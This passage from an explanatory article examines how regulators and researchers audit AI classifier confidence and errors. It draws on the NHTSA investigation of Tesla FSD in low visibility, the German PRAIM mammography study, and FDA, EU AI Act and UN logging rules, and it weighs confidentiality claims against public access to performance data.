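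Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's argument that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than signal, and that people drive with eyes and brains alone. That may be a fair argument about average performance, but the investigation concerns the conditions in which vision performs worst, where a second kind of sensor would be most useful. One of the internal documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for everything connected with it.

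Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on crash logs, alert thresholds and false braking. The error counts in request 15 were still due in August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. In its published documents so far, NHTSA has expressed concerns but not conclusions, and an engineering analysis is not a finding that a defect exists.

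Impaired visibility is only one kind of OOD input. A detector for glare, fog and dust isn't designed to flag a deer in clear daylight or a lorry lying on its side. Even if the detector works perfectly, the car's classifier could still misclassify both with high confidence.

A crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 may belong to this other group. A Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has shown that poor visibility played a part. Investigators could use the car's logs to check the first point and perhaps the second.

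### A monitored deployment in breast screening

Audits in clinics have one advantage over audits on roads because, for some patients, a biopsy or later examination eventually provides a reliable label. The German PRAIM study (Eisemann et al., 2025) used such labels to evaluate an AI system in routine breast screening at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It covered more than 460,000 women, and for about 260,000 of them at least one of the two radiologists used the system.

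The system used a form of selective prediction. It marked mammograms as normal when they looked clearly unsuspicious, marked a small number as highly suspicious, and left the rest unclassified. If a radiologist judged a mammogram marked highly suspicious to be normal, the software showed a warning prompting a second look.

Screening with the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the share of women called back for more tests was about the same. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the groups might have differed in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure.

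The warnings are more informative about the model itself. The software issued 3,959 of them, radiologists accepted 1,077, and those led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every five accepted warnings. It is harder to establish how many of the other 2,882 warnings were correct, because a woman whose radiologist overrules the warning may have no further tests. Cancers are also hard to count among the mammograms that the system marked as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these for further discussion anyway, and 20 of the women turned out to have cancer. The total is at least 20, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear only later, if at all.

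These are outcome rates at fixed thresholds, so they don't show whether the system's scores are calibrated. Evidence also builds up slowly in screening. Estimating a detection rate near 90% to within 5 points takes about 139 cancers, as in the earlier calculation for accuracy. At 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, a clinic would have to screen roughly 21,000 women to find that many. A single clinic might need years to notice a moderate decline, which is a strong reason to pool records across sites.

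The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. If an overconfident model contributes to a missed diagnosis, the error may go unreported because nobody connects it with the software. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance after release. That September it asked the public for practical ways to measure performance in real use and detect drift. Neither step required manufacturers to store confidence scores or measure calibration.

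The FDA also lets manufacturers get advance approval for specified changes to an AI device. This approval could in principle cover refitting a temperature or a threshold for a new hospital. The manufacturer would have to specify how many local labels it needs and how it will test the result, which would give it a reason to collect the data that an audit requires.

### What the rules require companies to record

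The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats many medical imaging systems as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life.

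These duties largely leave open what the log must contain. A hospital system that recorded only the time, the model version and the final label might satisfy much of Article 12, and an auditor could then compute accuracy but not calibration. The Act also requires suppliers to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Although the Act doesn't mention storing confidence scores, a supplier could reasonably decide that monitoring performance under Article 72 requires it.

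As adopted, the Act applies these articles to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until as late as 2 August 2028. The articles largely don't apply to cars, because the Act leaves approved vehicle types to separate vehicle legislation.

United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver having to watch the road. It requires these cars to record when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. This record helps establish whether the driver or the car was in control. In the Tempe crash, it would have shown the operator taking the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but not the system's changing classifications of the pedestrian as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", which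 explained the car's behaviour.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it name confidences or calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Collection and analysis of performance data | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Times of activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and collisions | No |
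| US crash reporting order for automated driving and driver assistance | Reports of certain crashes | No |
| FDA device reporting | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | No |

The two US reporting requirements in the table apply only after harm or a malfunction. The resulting reports can reveal that a problem exists, but they don't include the uneventful cases needed to estimate calibration. NHTSA requested more information in its letter to Tesla than any of these rules require, but it could send the letter only because it already had an investigation open.

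### Who should see the records

NHTSA can compel a manufacturer to answer its questions, with civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day and a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The public sees much less of this information than NHTSA does. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also redacts every description of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information.

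The case for wider access rests partly on the need to check companies' public claims. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, released by Senator Markey's office (2026), lawmakers wrote that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics, and that this exposed gaps in the agency's data collection. They asked whether NHTSA had independently checked Tesla's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving. In the accompanying statement, Markey's office called buyers' lack of reliable information a "classic market failure". Outside researchers have found errors in OOD benchmarks by inspecting the images, and they could also find errors that a regulator misses.

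In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that publication would show competitors how FSD works, what data the cars transmit and how the company investigates incidents. It added that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand, and it asked for confidentiality with no time limit. Tesla made further confidentiality requests in December 2025, for data on 22 incidents, and in March 2026, for data on eight more.

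Trade secrecy is a serious objection to publishing a detector's source code, training images or detailed logic. It is a weaker objection to publishing error counts by weather condition, which show how well a product works but reveal little about how to build it. Competitors could use poor figures in their advertising, but that commercial harm would come from buyers learning something relevant to their safety.

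The strength of the privacy objection depends on the type of record. Tesla pointed out that its 2024 submission contained a full vehicle identification number, which could identify a person. That number is easy to remove, and NHTSA already requires companies to supply a redacted public version alongside the confidential one. Video is harder to redact because it can show faces, number plates and the route to someone's home. Even without video, the exact time and place of a crash can identify the people in it. Medical scans raise similar problems. A table of confidences and outcomes avoids most of these problems if it is grouped so that no row describes a single journey or patient, and it would still be enough for a reliability diagram.

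Tesla asked for six more weeks on each of the eight delayed answers because locating and compiling the material would take longer than the deadline allowed. In a separate investigation into traffic violations by FSD, it asked for the same extension because of the volume of data, according to an NHTSA memo (2026). Storing a classifier's outputs takes little effort, so most of the work probably lies in finding and labelling the relevant cases, as Tesla's own account of its labelling limitations suggests. A company that continuously labels a random sample of drives would spread out that work and have error rates ready when a regulator asks for them.

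A regulator could also avoid much of the dispute by keeping its own labelled collection of clips with fog, glare, dust and clear air. The manufacturer would run the detector on them under supervision and return one confidence per clip. The regulator could then compute calibration, detection rates and false-alarm rates without seeing the software or any customer's journey. The clips would have to stay secret so that nobody could tune a detector to them, and they would go out of date as cameras changed. The test would cover only the conditions the regulator had thought to include.
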